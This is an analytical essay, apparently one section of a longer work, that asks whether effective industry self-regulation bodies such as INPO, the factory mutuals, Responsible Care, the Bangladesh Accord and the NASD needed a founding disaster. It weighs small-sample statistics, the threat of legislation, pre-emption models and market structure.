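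Paper mills are the best evidence that the mutuals did more than pick safe customers. Losses on paper mills had been far above average. The mutuals considered dropping the mills, but instead raised their rates, persuaded the owners to change how they built, and helped set up a separate mutual in 1887 with paper makers as directors. Over roughly the next ten years, the Boston company had no loss above $5,000 on any paper mill. Nobody compared these mills with uninsured ones, and Atkinson was not a neutral witness, but choosing better customers can't easily explain the change.

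The mutuals also tightened their rules before a disaster forced them to. Around 1880 Atkinson decided that taller mills, faster machinery and new oils would eventually make the system fail, and he insisted on automatic sprinklers over the firm opposition of two colleagues. Within twenty years nearly every mill had them. Electric lighting caused frequent small fires in its first year, and the mutuals' experts learned enough from them to write rules for installing it. By 1900 the Boston company had suffered no considerable loss from electricity.

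Like the evidence for INPO, the evidence that the factory mutuals were effective consists of a plausible mechanism and a good trend without a proper comparison, though it is more specific in places. Anyone who counts INPO as effective on that basis should count the mutuals too. A stricter test would exclude both, and the rule would lose its best example.

### Are these harms too small to count?

One objection is that video games and mill fires can't refute a rule about catastrophes. This is fair for the ESRB, because selling the wrong game to a 14-year-old does limited damage, and the FTC can measure how often it happens by sending teenagers to try to buy games.

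It is less fair for the mills, where an accident could kill many people. The Pemberton mill in Massachusetts, which the Boston mutual insured, collapsed in 1860 because of a defective iron post and then caught fire, killing scores of workers. This was 25 years after Allen's company began, so it can't count as a founding disaster. Still, the mutuals kept their records in dollars, and even the worst mill accident was far smaller than Bhopal.

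The frequency of accidents matters more than their size here. Mill fires were common enough for Atkinson to count them, identify a cause, fix it and see whether the losses stopped. An industry that expects one terrible accident every fifty years can learn this way only from near misses and small failures. Trout argues that insurers have the most room to reduce harm when the risk is a catastrophe that would hurt people other than the firm's customers, because ordinary market pressure is weak in such cases and people are especially bad at judging such risks. His argument is about what insurers could do, and it depends on their finding a way to tell careful firms from careless ones.

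The mutuals had trouble with very large fires. Atkinson thought their method would not work in crowded city districts, where an owner might have a dangerous neighbor he could not control. In 1914 a fire destroyed about a third of Salem, Massachusetts, including the mills of the Naumkeag Steam Cotton Company, according to Smith's report for the mutuals' inspection department, *Salem Conflagration and Destruction of the Mills of Naumkeag Steam Cotton Co*.

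But restricting the rule to catastrophes makes counterexamples almost impossible to recognize. Suppose the firms in some industry set up a body to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened, and it works perfectly. There would be no catastrophes before or after, so nobody could prove that the body had done anything, and it would be classed as "never measured". Among bodies for catastrophic risk, there would therefore seem to be no effective ones without a founding disaster, even if some existed. The only way around this is to judge such bodies by lesser failures, as researchers did when they used unplanned shutdowns to judge nuclear plants.

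### How much can so few cases prove?

There is no standard list of effective industry bodies for catastrophic risk. Counting generously, three of the bodies discussed so far qualify: INPO, WANO since its reforms after Fukushima, and the Accord in Bangladesh. All three followed a disaster. If we accept them despite the gaps in the evidence, the next question is how strongly three out of three supports a general rule.

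Let *q* be the true share of effective bodies that arise without a disaster. If we sample *n* effective bodies independently, the chance that every one of them followed a disaster is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

| True share without a disaster (*q*) | 1 body | 3 bodies | 8 bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 43% |
| 30% | 70% | 34% | 6% |
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 0.4% |

If three in ten effective bodies arise without a disaster, a sample of three has a 34 percent chance of containing none of them. With eight cases the chance falls to 6 percent, which would be fairly strong evidence against a share that high. By the usual 5 percent standard, three cases rule out only values of *q* above about 63 percent. Even if more than half of effective bodies arose without a disaster, a sample like this one would not be very surprising.

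INPO and WANO are hardly the independent cases the formula assumes, since they belong to the same industry and share members. Counting them as one leaves two cases and raises the 34 percent to 49 percent.

The sample is also biased toward famous cases. In the earlier invented example, observers hear of 90 percent of the successes that followed a disaster but only 25 percent of the others. If *q* is really 30 percent, only about 11 percent of the successes they hear about arose without a disaster. The chance that three known successes all followed a disaster then rises from 34 to 71 percent, and with eight known successes, the chance that all eight did rises from 6 to 41 percent.

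None of this means that *q* is 30 percent. For catastrophic risks it could be zero. There are just too few cases to tell.

### When nearly everyone has had a disaster

Even a long list of effective bodies that all followed disasters might mean very little. A condition that is nearly always present will pass a test of necessity without explaining anything. Oxygen, for example, is necessary for a stock market crash, but it is also present on all the days when the market doesn't crash. The political scientists Bear Braumoeller and Gary Goertz discussed this problem of trivial necessity in a 2000 article on how to test for necessary conditions.

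Disasters may be like this in old, dangerous industries. Suppose that 95 percent of such industries have had a severe accident and that accidents have no effect on self-regulation. The chance that ten effective bodies would all come from industries that have had one is still 0.95¹⁰, or 60 percent.

Fire insurance first appeared in Britain after the Great Fire of London in 1666, according to Baranoff, a historian of the business, and mutual societies predominated. If the definition of a founding disaster did not exclude such old events, one could attribute the factory mutuals to that fire, which happened 169 years before they were founded. But founders who want to persuade reluctant competitors will naturally point to the latest accident, whether or not they would have acted without it.

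Industries that failed to regulate themselves effectively can't refute the claim that a disaster is necessary, but they can show whether the claim is trivial. If industries with weak bodies or none have had disasters just as often as industries with effective ones, a disaster doesn't distinguish the two groups. The oil industry had the *Exxon Valdez* spill and produced a code of recommended practices, so at least one failure had a disaster, as the successes did. The details of such tests are in dispute. *Watching Your Posterior* (2002) is Braumoeller and Goertz's reply to a Bayesian method that Jason Seawright had proposed as an alternative to both theirs and Dion's.

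The age of an industry matters too. If dangerous industries each have a 5 percent chance of a severe accident every year, 40 percent of them will have had one after 10 years, 72 percent after 25 years (about the time between the opening of nuclear power to private companies and the founding of INPO), and 92 percent after 50 years. Firms that take 50 years to organize will therefore nearly always have had an accident first, even if it did not prompt them to organize. The most informative cases would be dangerous industries whose firms tried to organize in the first decade or so, when many such industries had not yet had a disaster.

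## Is the threat of legislation the real cause?

Firms often organize when they fear legislation. American game publishers set up their ratings board after Senate hearings, although nobody had died, and the nuclear utilities announced INPO while a presidential commission was still deciding what to recommend. If fear of legislation is what makes firms act, disasters may matter only because they are especially likely to create that fear. They may matter even less if firms in an unpopular industry were already afraid.

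### Two causal diagrams

In one causal diagram, a disaster creates the threat of legislation, and the threat leads to self-regulation. For example, a reactor melts down, Congress starts drafting bills, and the utilities set up a safety body to head them off. The threat is then a mediator, and the disaster is still a cause of the safety body because it caused the threat.

In the other diagram, both arrows start from hostility that existed before the accident. One runs to the disaster, meaning the accident's becoming a national crisis, because people who already distrust an industry will take an accident as proof that they were right. The other runs to self-regulation, because executives who know that voters dislike them have reason to organize even without an accident. No arrow connects the disaster with self-regulation, so hostility is a confounder and the firms would have founded their safety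 body without the disaster.

The chemical industry fits the hostility diagram fairly well. More Americans viewed it unfavorably than favorably in 1980, four years before Bhopal, and the Canadian companies had written their statement of good intentions by 1979. The nuclear industry fits it badly. Nuclear power had many opponents before Three Mile Island, and California had passed a law in 1976 that blocked new reactors until there was a way to dispose of their waste. Yet the utilities founded INPO only after a reactor melted down. Hostility probably still increased the accident's effect, since a friendlier public might have treated it as an expensive equipment failure.

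### Why holding the threat constant can mislead

Finding that disasters make no difference among industries that faced the same threat of legislation would not show that only the threat matters. To see why, suppose a researcher studies 200 industries, half of which had a disaster, and counts how many built an effective safety body.

| | Had a disaster | Had no disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Strong threat of legislation | 40 of 80 | 10 of 20 |
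| Weak threat | 2 of 20 | 8 of 80 |
| All industries | 42 of 100 | 18 of 100 |

Half of the industries under a strong threat built an effective body, compared with a tenth of those under a weak threat, and in both groups the rate was the same with or without a disaster. A researcher who holds the threat constant will therefore find that disasters have no effect. But if the disasters raised the threat in most of those 80 industries, they more than doubled the success rate, from 18 to 42 percent, and holding the threat constant hides that effect.

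Statisticians call a variable that spoils an estimate in this way a "bad control". *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) explains the problem. *Bad Controls*, a chapter of an online guide to data analysis, simulates 10,000 observations in which *x* raises *z* and *z* raises *y*, making *z* a mediator. By construction, raising *x* by one raises *y* by one on average, but an analyst who controls for *z* will find almost no effect of *x*.

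If the rows of the table were instead labeled "hostile public" and "friendly public", and the researcher had measured public opinion before any of the accidents, the right conclusion from the same numbers would be the opposite. Hostility would have made accidents more likely to turn into disasters for the industry, and it would also have made firms organize. The researcher would then be right to compare industries with equally hostile publics, and that comparison would show that the disasters had no further effect on whether firms organized.

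A researcher can't tell from the table alone which set of labels is right. Timing helps, because an accident can't have affected an opinion poll taken the year before, whereas a poll taken the year after could reflect the accident, older hostility, or both.

If both diagrams are partly right, comparing industries under the same threat of legislation causes another problem. Industries that faced a strong threat without a disaster must have faced it for some other reason, probably because the public already disliked them. The comparison is then between disliked industries and industries that had a disaster. If public dislike also directly pushes firms to organize, disasters will look less useful than they are. This makes it hard to measure the effects a disaster has other than through the threat, such as teaching engineers how to prevent the next one or frightening insurers.

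Neither diagram makes a disaster necessary, but they differ on what could replace it. If the threat of legislation is a mediator, hearings, a change of government or a lawsuit could create that threat instead. If hostility is a confounder, firms that are unpopular enough will organize without a disaster.

### What firms would pay to avoid a law

Herbert Phillips, the technical director of the American home appliance manufacturers' association, once said that the only way for an industry to avoid regulation was to "move faster than the government". Economists call this pre-emption, and a short sum captures the basic incentive. Let *L* be what a law would cost the firms, *p*₀ the chance that the government passes it if they do nothing, and *p*₁ the chance if they regulate themselves. Firms that care only about expected costs will spend up to

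(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L*

on self-regulation. The table gives three invented cases in which the law would cost 100.

| | Chance of a law if firms do nothing | Chance if they self-regulate | Most they would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet times | 10% | 5% | 5 |
| After a disaster | 60% | 5% | 55 |
| Law certain either way | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The disaster makes firms willing to pay eleven times as much, but only because it raises the chance of a law. A Senate hearing that raised the chance to 60 percent would make them willing to pay the same amount.

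The last row shows that a disaster can also weaken the incentive to self-regulate by making legislation certain. Once lawmakers have made up their minds, firms gain nothing by trying to change them, although they may still want to prepare for the new rules or influence the details. This may partly explain why the oil industry's code after the *Exxon Valdez* spill demanded so little, since Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the same year the industry launched the code.

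Published models of pre-emption are more elaborate. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modeled a regulator and a polluting firm that can agree on how much pollution the firm will cut. If they fail to agree, legislation follows with some probability. In this model, there is always an agreement that benefits both sides, because it can save both of them money compared with legislation. The firm generally has to cut more when legislation is more likely, and it may cut as much as would be best for society if legislation is likely enough. This is consistent with the zero in the table because Segerson and Miceli's firm can avoid the law by agreeing, however likely the law would otherwise be, while the firms in the last row of the table can't avoid it by doing anything.

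When several firms are involved, each would prefer the others to pay for avoiding legislation. Segerson and Miceli found that this free-riding can make an agreement less likely, but it need not prevent one. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, considered an industry that will face an emissions tax unless its firms collectively meet a target, and found that some firms still have reason to take part while the rest do nothing.

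Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, asked where the threat of legislation comes from. In their model, set out at length in a 1998 draft, firms first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Citizens see this cut and decide whether to organize and lobby for more. If they do, the firms lobby back, and the government orders some further cut. The firms then make and sell their products. Each side looks ahead, so the firms choose their voluntary cut knowing how citizens will respond.

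Political action is expensive for citizens, who have to find out what the pollution does to them, find one another, and agree on what to ask for. The firms can take advantage of that. Suppose citizens could win a clean-up worth 40 to them, but organizing and lobbying would cost them 15. They would come out 25 ahead, so a voluntary clean-up worth slightly more than 25 is enough to keep them at home. If organizing became easier and the whole campaign cost only 5, the firms would have to offer slightly more than 35. (The real model is more complicated, because a voluntary clean-up also changes how hard each side would fight.)

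When it is very hard for citizens to organize, they will stay out of politics whatever happens, and the firms do nothing. The firms do more as organizing gets easier, but only up to a point. When it is very easy, satisfying the citizens through voluntary measures can cost more than fighting them, and the firms may abandon those measures altogether. Maxwell and colleagues therefore warn that paying for citizens to take part in politics could backfire. They also show that, under certain conditions, both sides do better with pre-emption than with a political fight. This is a fairly modest endorsement, because in their model a fight already produces weaker rules than would be best for society, and pre-emption can produce weaker ones still.

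### Buying the appearance of safety

Maxwell and colleagues assume that the voluntary cut is binding, for instance because a firm has built it into its machinery, and that citizens can see it. Neither assumption suits an industry trying to prevent a rare catastrophe, because outsiders can't easily see whether a company is being careful, and the company can become less careful as soon as they stop looking.

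Without those assumptions, the model predicts only that firms will buy whatever makes the law less likely. The firms in the earlier example would pay up to 55 after a disaster. Suppose a real safety program would cost 50 and cut the chance of a law to 5 percent, while a code of conduct with a good advertising campaign would do the same for 10. The firms would be 40 better off with the code. They would choose the safety program only if lawmakers could tell the difference, or if preventing accidents saved the firms enough money in other ways.

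Lawmakers may not be hard to satisfy. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which relatively modest voluntary programs made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek tougher environmental regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. People who have just been evacuated from their town are probably harder to placate than participants in an experiment, but the result implies that an industry can get political credit for persuading every company to join a program, even one that requires little.

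Companies have tried to use self-regulation in this way. Maxwell and colleagues cite a 1990 report that Union Carbide, the Responsible Care member whose plant had leaked at Bhopal, had given the program as its reason for refusing to adopt stricter environmental practices.

A stronger threat is therefore likely to produce more self-regulation, but not necessarily more effective self-regulation. This could explain why Bhopal led to a program as undemanding as Responsible Care.

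### Toxic releases in fifty states

Maxwell and colleagues also tested whether firms regulate themselves more when the threat of legislation is greater. Releases of the 17 toxic chemicals they studied fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992, when the chemicals were, by their account, unregulated.

For each state and year, they divided the releases by the value of the goods shipped by the seven industries that released most of them. To measure the threat of regulation, they used the number of Sierra Club and Natural Resources Defense Council members per capita. People who join such environmental groups care about pollution and already have an organization that can lobby.

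Pollution may itself affect membership, since environmentalists might prefer to live in clean states. The economists therefore used instrumental variables, as some of the Responsible Care studies did, predicting each state's membership from characteristics such as education, population and how people voted in 1988. States with higher predicted membership had lower releases per dollar of goods, and the difference was highly significant.

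This is decent evidence that organized critics make companies cut pollution, but weaker evidence that they do so through the threat of legislation. Sierra Club members can also sue a company, complain to the plant manager or embarrass it in the local newspaper. The instruments are also open to doubt, because well-educated states might have newer factories.

The comparison is only weak evidence against disasters as a cause, because every state had lived through the same ones. The states differed in their ongoing level of public concern, which is close to the hostility in the second causal diagram. This concern apparently made companies do more even where nothing had recently gone wrong.

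Even so, the figures exist only because Congress, largely in response to Bhopal, passed a law in 1986 that made factories report their toxic releases. The government first published the results in June 1989. Maxwell and colleagues cite one study that found the companies concerned lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value that day, and another that found the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. They also suggest that publication made it easier for citizens to organize, which in their model increases the threat of legislation. Releases per dollar of goods fell in every state except Montana.

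If this account is right, Bhopal led to a disclosure law, and that law was still putting pressure on companies years later, without another accident. Congress could have passed the same law after a scandal or a committee report, though it would have had more trouble getting the votes.

These were also cuts by individual companies, so they help show what motivates firms, but not whether a shared body can make its members keep their commitments.

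### A threat with no disaster behind it

Metal finishers coat and plate metal parts, mostly in small, family-sized businesses. In 1995 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wastewater limits for a group of industries that included metal finishing. The proposal was routine rule-making, not a response to an accident, so it is a rare chance to see the effect of a legal threat without a disaster.

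While the proposal was pending, the EPA and several trade associations launched a voluntary scheme, the Strategic Goals Program. Members promised to meet targets by 2002, such as halving their water use and the metals they released into air and water. They got free technical advice and could compare their performance with other members'. Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2009), in *Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers*, studied 199 facilities, 65 of which had joined.

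Average air emissions at these facilities fell by 49 percent between 1995 and 2003, but by only 7 percent among members. A few very dirty plants outside the program account for much of that gap, so the comparison is unfair to the program. After allowing for such differences between plants, Brouhle and colleagues still found that joining had little or no effect over the whole period. Members made more progress than non-members in the later years, so the advice may have taken time to work.

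The threat of regulation, by contrast, was associated with significant cuts by both members and non-members. Both groups reacted strongly to the original proposal and again after 2001, when the EPA proposed stricter limits. The legal threat seems to have caused most of the cuts, rather than the voluntary program.

The study's measure of the threat has a weakness. It used the share of each plant's emissions that came from chemicals the proposed rule would cover, and looked at whether that share fell as the plant's total emissions fell. A plant that cut those chemicals for an unrelated reason, such as losing a customer who wanted chrome plating, would look as if it had responded to the threat. The study also measured air emissions, while the rule was about wastewater, but this is less of a problem than it sounds because the same processes produce both.

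In February 2003 the EPA exempted metal finishers from the final rule. Its stated reason was the cost, not the companies' progress in cleaning up. Its analysts had found that about half of the independent shops would have had to close. The companies had apparently spent eight years cleaning up in response to a rule that never applied to them. The threat was credible while it lasted, since the agency had argued against exempting the industry as late as 2001.

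### Promises made under pressure

Many researchers would find the metal finishers' case unsurprising. Aragón-Correa, Marcus and Vogel (2020) reviewed the research in *The Effects of Mandatory and Voluntary Regulatory Pressures on Firms' Environmental Strategies* and concluded that mandatory rules typically improve companies' environmental performance a good deal, while voluntary pressures alone are unlikely to achieve much. In another review, Segerson (2018) noted that several scholars expect voluntary programs to work best alongside a strong regulatory threat. According to the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, effective programs rely on campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members.

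Research on the Clean Air Act complicates this advice. The EPA's Audit Policy reduces penalties for companies that check their own compliance, report the violations they find, and fix them. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) found that facilities that committed to policing themselves later had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. They argue that reporting one's own violations is a more believable sign of good intentions than signing a code of conduct, because the company gives something up by doing it. But they found strong evidence of improvement only among facilities that already had clean records, and no significant improvement among those with a history of violations.

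In a 2010 follow-up article in *Administrative Science Quarterly*, Short and Toffel studied when such commitments lead to real changes, using data from 1993 to 2003 on facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and less likely if they had made those commitments under an explicit threat of sanctions.

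Short and Toffel's explanation is that a manager who chooses to self-regulate feels some obligation to do it properly, and that a threat can replace this with a wish to do the minimum that satisfies the regulator. Another possible explanation is that a threat brings in reluctant companies that would never have volunteered, and these are likely to break their promises more often. Threats would then make companies' promises less reliable on average without damaging anyone's motives. If threats do damage motives, regulators should make fewer of them, but if they only bring in reluctant companies, they may still be worth making, provided that somebody checks on those companies afterwards.

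Either way, an explicit threat of sanctions against a particular facility differs from the chance that Congress will regulate a whole industry. A chemical executive worried about Congress may have felt free to decide how to respond. The 2010 result therefore doesn't refute the pre-emption model, which is mainly about why firms make commitments, but it is a good reason not to assume that whatever persuades firms to commit will also make them follow through. Close inspection seems to help with follow-through. Responsible Care had none in its early years, while both INPO and the NRC inspected nuclear plants.

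In the earlier study, regulators rewarded self-policing facilities that had clean records by inspecting them less. Those facilities improved anyway, so the reward may have done no harm. But if close surveillance helps make companies keep their promises to police themselves, a regulator that reduces surveillance whenever an industry makes such a promise could make the promise less likely to be kept.

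### Stockbrokers and the law that came first

The self-regulatory body for American stockbrokers is one of the oldest and most powerful in the country, and its history fits neither a pure disaster story nor the pre-emption model. The stock market crashed in October 1929 and had lost nearly nine-tenths of its value by 1932. Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 1934 to regulate the markets. The SEC could oversee the stock exchanges, which were few and had their own rules, but thousands of small dealers traded shares outside them.

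The dealers had tried to regulate themselves under one of President Roosevelt's industrial recovery programs, but the Supreme Court struck the program down in 1935. They kept a voluntary committee going, but it had little power. In 1938 Congress passed the Maloney Act, which allowed dealers to form associations to write rules and punish members under the SEC's supervision. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered the next year. In 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which now oversees more than 3,000 firms.

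The crash was probably a founding disaster by the definition used here, although the NASD's founders were responding at least as directly to the new laws. The crash took ten years to lead to the NASD, and hostility to stock promoters was much older than the crash. Kansas had passed a law against fraudulent share sales in 1911, and nearly every state had one by 1933. That hostility had not produced a national body of dealers before the crash, so it can't be the whole explanation. The crash and the Depression that followed seem to have moved Congress to act.

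Pre-emption can't explain the NASD either, because a law was already in force when the dealers founded it, and a second law, the Maloney Act, gave it its powers. The Act also made membership worth paying for, because members could give each other discounts that they refused to outsiders, which might otherwise have broken antitrust law. In 1983 Congress removed the option of dealing with the SEC directly, so most firms that sold shares to the public had to join. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC when the Maloney Act passed, later described the government's role in self-regulation as keeping a loaded shotgun "behind the door".

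A disaster can also lead to self-regulation through actual legislation, when a law creates the self-regulatory body. Such a body doesn't depend on how frightened its members are. It avoids the weak penalties that Responsible Care had, but it is much less independent of government.

The NASD needed oversight even though a statute backed it. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers in many of the most active Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide and cost investors money. The NASD, which ran the market, had not stopped the practice. In 1996 the SEC censured the NASD and required it to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years.

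It is also unclear whether FINRA is effective in the strict sense. A study of FINRA's public records by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that about 7 percent of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44 percent of that half were working in the industry again within a year. Nobody knows what those figures would be if the SEC had policed the dealers alone since 1938.

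## Do market structure and shared exposure explain the pattern?

Nuclear utilities and chemical companies both had a disaster and both feared new laws, but the utilities built a strict safety body, INPO, while the chemical companies built a lenient one. Differences between the two industries may explain this. The nuclear industry had fewer firms, which ran similar reactors and hardly competed with one another. INPO could also punish members that performed badly. Of these explanations, the power to punish fits the evidence best, though there are few cases.

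### Why firms don't organize

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that groups often fail to act on an interest that all their members share. If one chemical company pays to make its industry safer and better trusted, the others benefit even if they pay nothing, so each would rather free-ride. He concluded that a large group of self-interested members will do nothing for their common benefit unless something forces them to contribute or rewards those who do.

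A small group can sometimes avoid this problem. Let *V* be what a safety body would be worth to the whole industry, *F* one firm's share of that benefit, and *C* the cost of the body. A firm would pay for the entire body by itself if

*F* × *V* > *C*.

Suppose the body is worth 100 to the industry and costs 10. In an industry of five equal firms, each would gain 20, so any of them would pay for it alone. With 60 equal firms, each would gain only 1.7, and with 180, less than 0.6. Unequal firms help, because a firm that gets 15 percent of the benefit would pay even if it had hundreds of competitors. The small firms would then benefit without paying, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. The large firm would also spend too little from the industry's point of view, since it would ignore the benefit to everyone else.

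King and Lenox apply this to DuPont. They think the company had so much at stake in the chemical industry's reputation that joining Responsible Care was worthwhile whatever other firms did. They also note that many tests of Olson's theory have produced conflicting results.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later found many communities that had managed shared fisheries, forests and water supplies without an outside authority. As Barnett and King summarize her argument, this can work when people can negotiate common rules, see whether others follow them, and enforce them. Lenox (2003) gives examples of enforcement in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*. In some New England lobstering communities, people cut the buoys off the traps of those who overfish, and merchants at medieval fairs threw out traders who broke their agreements. Modern companies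 have fewer options. They can't destroy a rival's property, antitrust law stops them from organizing a boycott, and a company that doesn't like its punishment can usually leave the program.

### How many nuclear operators were there?

People who compare nuclear power with other industries often point out how few companies run reactors. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* lists the small number of utilities, 26, among the differences that would make it hard for the oil industry to copy INPO. Petroleum News reported that the commission on the BP oil spill also thought INPO's design would need some rethinking for such a fragmented industry.

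But the count of 26 utilities dates from about 2010, after years of mergers and sales. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Program Summary Report* for June 30, 1979, three months after the accident at Three Mile Island, lists 70 licensed reactors and 41 license holders. A few shared a parent company, such as Metropolitan Edison (which ran Three Mile Island) and Jersey Central. Another 19 companies and public bodies were building their first reactors. INPO also admitted utilities that were still building, so about 60 organizations had to agree to join.

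That is a third of the roughly 180 members of the chemical association, but still far too many for Olson's small-group solution to work easily. The industry wasn't concentrated either. Commonwealth Edison in Illinois had seven reactors and no other license holder had more than three, so the four largest operators ran only 16 of the 70 reactors, or 23 percent. More than half of the operators had just one. An industry like this should have found it hard to organize, and it did not organize for 25 years.

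The similar technology of nuclear plants is a more convincing advantage. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Facilities License Application Record* (1980), all but one of the operating power reactors are of two types, both cooled by ordinary water. A valve that sticks at one plant is therefore a useful warning to many others, and an engineer from one plant can judge how another is run. Chemical companies had less in common. The accidents that Barnett and King studied happened in 22 branches of industry, and a paint maker may learn little from a fire at a fertilizer plant.

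### Companies that didn't want one another's customers

The lack of competition fits the nuclear case better than concentration does. Olson pointed out that firms selling in the same market would like their rivals to disappear, because one firm's sale is another's loss, but when the same firms lobby for lower taxes, they want as many allies as possible. Nuclear utilities sold electricity in separate territories, so they had little reason to treat one another as rivals. If a plant in Pennsylvania closed, a utility in Illinois gained no customers, and it might face tougher regulation.

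Separate territories may also have helped because customers couldn't switch to another utility, and state commissions often let a utility pass its costs on to them. Better training and inspections therefore cost a utility's shareholders less than they would have cost a chemical company's shareholders. The utilities may have spent generously on safety partly for this reason.

INPO's later history is a rough test of whether it depended on its members not competing. If it did, it should have weakened after 1999, when utilities began selling reactors to companies that competed on price, but as of 2011 no member had tried to leave. Perhaps a lack of competition matters more for founding such a body than for keeping it going. But the number of operators also fell over the same period, which may have made up for the extra competition.

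Separate territories alone are not enough, because electric utilities also had them when they were dealing with coal ash. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling cites the case as a warning. The utilities opposed government rules on toxic ash from their power plants and relied on a voluntary "Action Plan" drawn up by an industry group, and the Environmental Protection Agency held off on regulating. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of ash onto nearby land and into rivers. The dam's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, also ran nuclear plants and belonged to INPO.

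So the same company was part of a strict program for reactors and a loose one for ash. The ash program had neither a founding disaster nor a strong regulator behind it, so we can't tell from the comparison which absence mattered. But the comparison does rule out the idea that utilities cooperate well on safety simply because they don't compete.

Having few firms is not enough either. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let a handful of global investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary program. The commission's chairman ended the program in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed". The comparison is loose because the banks did not police one another through a shared body, though they were few enough to do so.

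### The power to punish

The bodies whose membership is known allow a slightly better comparison.

| Body | Members at or near the start | Did members compete for customers? | Penalty for doing badly | How well it worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | About 60 | Hardly | Trouble with insurer, peers and regulator | Probably made plants safer |
| WANO, until 2011 | 150 | Mostly not | None | Progress stalled after about 2005 |
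| Responsible Care, 1990s | About 180 | Yes | None in practice | No sign that it cut pollution |
| Accord in Bangladesh | About 220 | Yes | Factories lost their customers | Probably made workers safer |

The Accord had the most members, and they competed for the same shoppers, yet it has some of the best evidence of success. WANO's members mostly worked in different countries and competed little, but many neglected their reviews. The stronger bodies differ from the weaker ones in having a real penalty, not in the number of firms or the amount of competition. The New England factory mutuals fit this pattern too. Mill owners competed to sell cloth, but their insurance company could cancel the policy of any owner who failed to maintain standards.

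This agrees with research elsewhere. According to the Tuck School of Business, which compared findings from several industries, an effective program most needs a direct way to penalize firms that don't comply. King has added that outsiders need good information about what members are doing. INPO keeps its grades secret but lets the insurer see them, and King and Lenox report that INPO had twice taken its own assessment to the regulator.

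Four or five cases are too few to settle the matter, especially since they are famous ones. The Accord also mostly punished its members' suppliers, which is easier than punishing the members. And penalties may be as much a sign of success as a cause of it, because founders who seriously want to reduce accidents will be more willing to accept them.

### What existed before the accident

A factor can confound or moderate a disaster's effect only if the disaster didn't create it. The separate territories, the similar reactors, the number of operators and the federal government's power to close a plant all existed before the accident in March 1979. INPO's grades and the insurer's demand that utilities belong to INPO came later. They are mediators, part of how the accident had its effect, so holding them constant would hide some of that effect.

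The similarity of the reactors could be a confounder. It made common rules easier to write, and it also meant that many plants shared the same faults, so one of those faults was more likely to eventually cause an accident somewhere. The large number of inexperienced operators may have made an accident more likely while making it harder for the industry to organize, which would make disasters look less helpful than they are.

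The utilities' separate territories probably had little effect on whether a reactor melted down, but they made it easier for the utilities to respond together once one had. They therefore mainly moderated the accident's effect, and are a plausible reason why Three Mile Island led to stronger self-regulation than Bhopal did. They can't have produced INPO on their own, because the utilities had the same territories in 1978, before the accident.

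### What Bhopal did to other companies' share prices

The push may have come from a change in how much each company stood to lose from the others' mistakes. INPO's founding chairman said of the period after Three Mile Island, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." Barnett and King measured this exposure in the chemical industry, and their study is the best evidence that a disaster itself has an effect.

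They searched newspapers and wire services for accidents at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, and found 359 candidates, including some chlorine burns in swimming pools. Removing irrelevant events and those with too little information left 123. They then dropped 15 accidents that hurt nobody, 15 that coincided with other important company news, and Bhopal itself because it was so extreme, which left 92.

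For each accident, they looked at the share prices of other companies with chemical operations, 735 of them over the whole period. Share prices move for many reasons, so they first used the previous 254 trading days to estimate how each company's shares normally moved with the market:

expected return = *a* + *b* × market return.

Suppose *a* is zero and *b* is 1.2 for some company. If the market rises by 1 percent on the day of a rival's accident, the company's shares should rise by 1.2 percent. If they fall by 0.3 percent instead, the abnormal return is −1.5 percent. The sum of the abnormal returns up to the fifth day after the accident estimates how much investors thought the accident had hurt a company that was not involved in it.

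Barnett and King then compared these losses before Bhopal, between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and afterwards, controlling for the number of people injured in the accident and whether anyone died. The table gives their estimates for a company with a plant in the same branch of the industry as the accident, after an average accident that injured three or four employees. The last column is a rough calculation from the number of observations in each period.

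| Period | Loss in share value | Share of observations | Accidents, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Bhopal (1980–84) | 0.3% | 4% | 4 |
| After Bhopal, before the program (1985–89) | 1.1% | 17% | 15 |
| After the program began (1990–2000) | Close to zero | 79% | 70 |

In the late 1980s, a chemical company worth $5 billion could expect to lose about $55 million, or 1.1 percent of its value, when another company had an ordinary accident. Over the whole period, companies responsible for an average accident lost only a little more, about 1.4 percent of their value.

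The pattern held when Barnett and King controlled for permanent differences between companies. With that control, losses were 1.06 percentage points smaller before Bhopal than in 1985–89, and 0.79 points smaller after the program began.

### Could something else have changed?

The main weakness is the estimate in the first row of the table, which rests on about four accidents. The study has 30,751 observations in total because it counts each company's reaction to each accident separately. These reactions aren't independent, since hundreds of chemical companies' shares moved on the same days in response to the same news, so the true margins of error are probably a good deal wider than the published ones.

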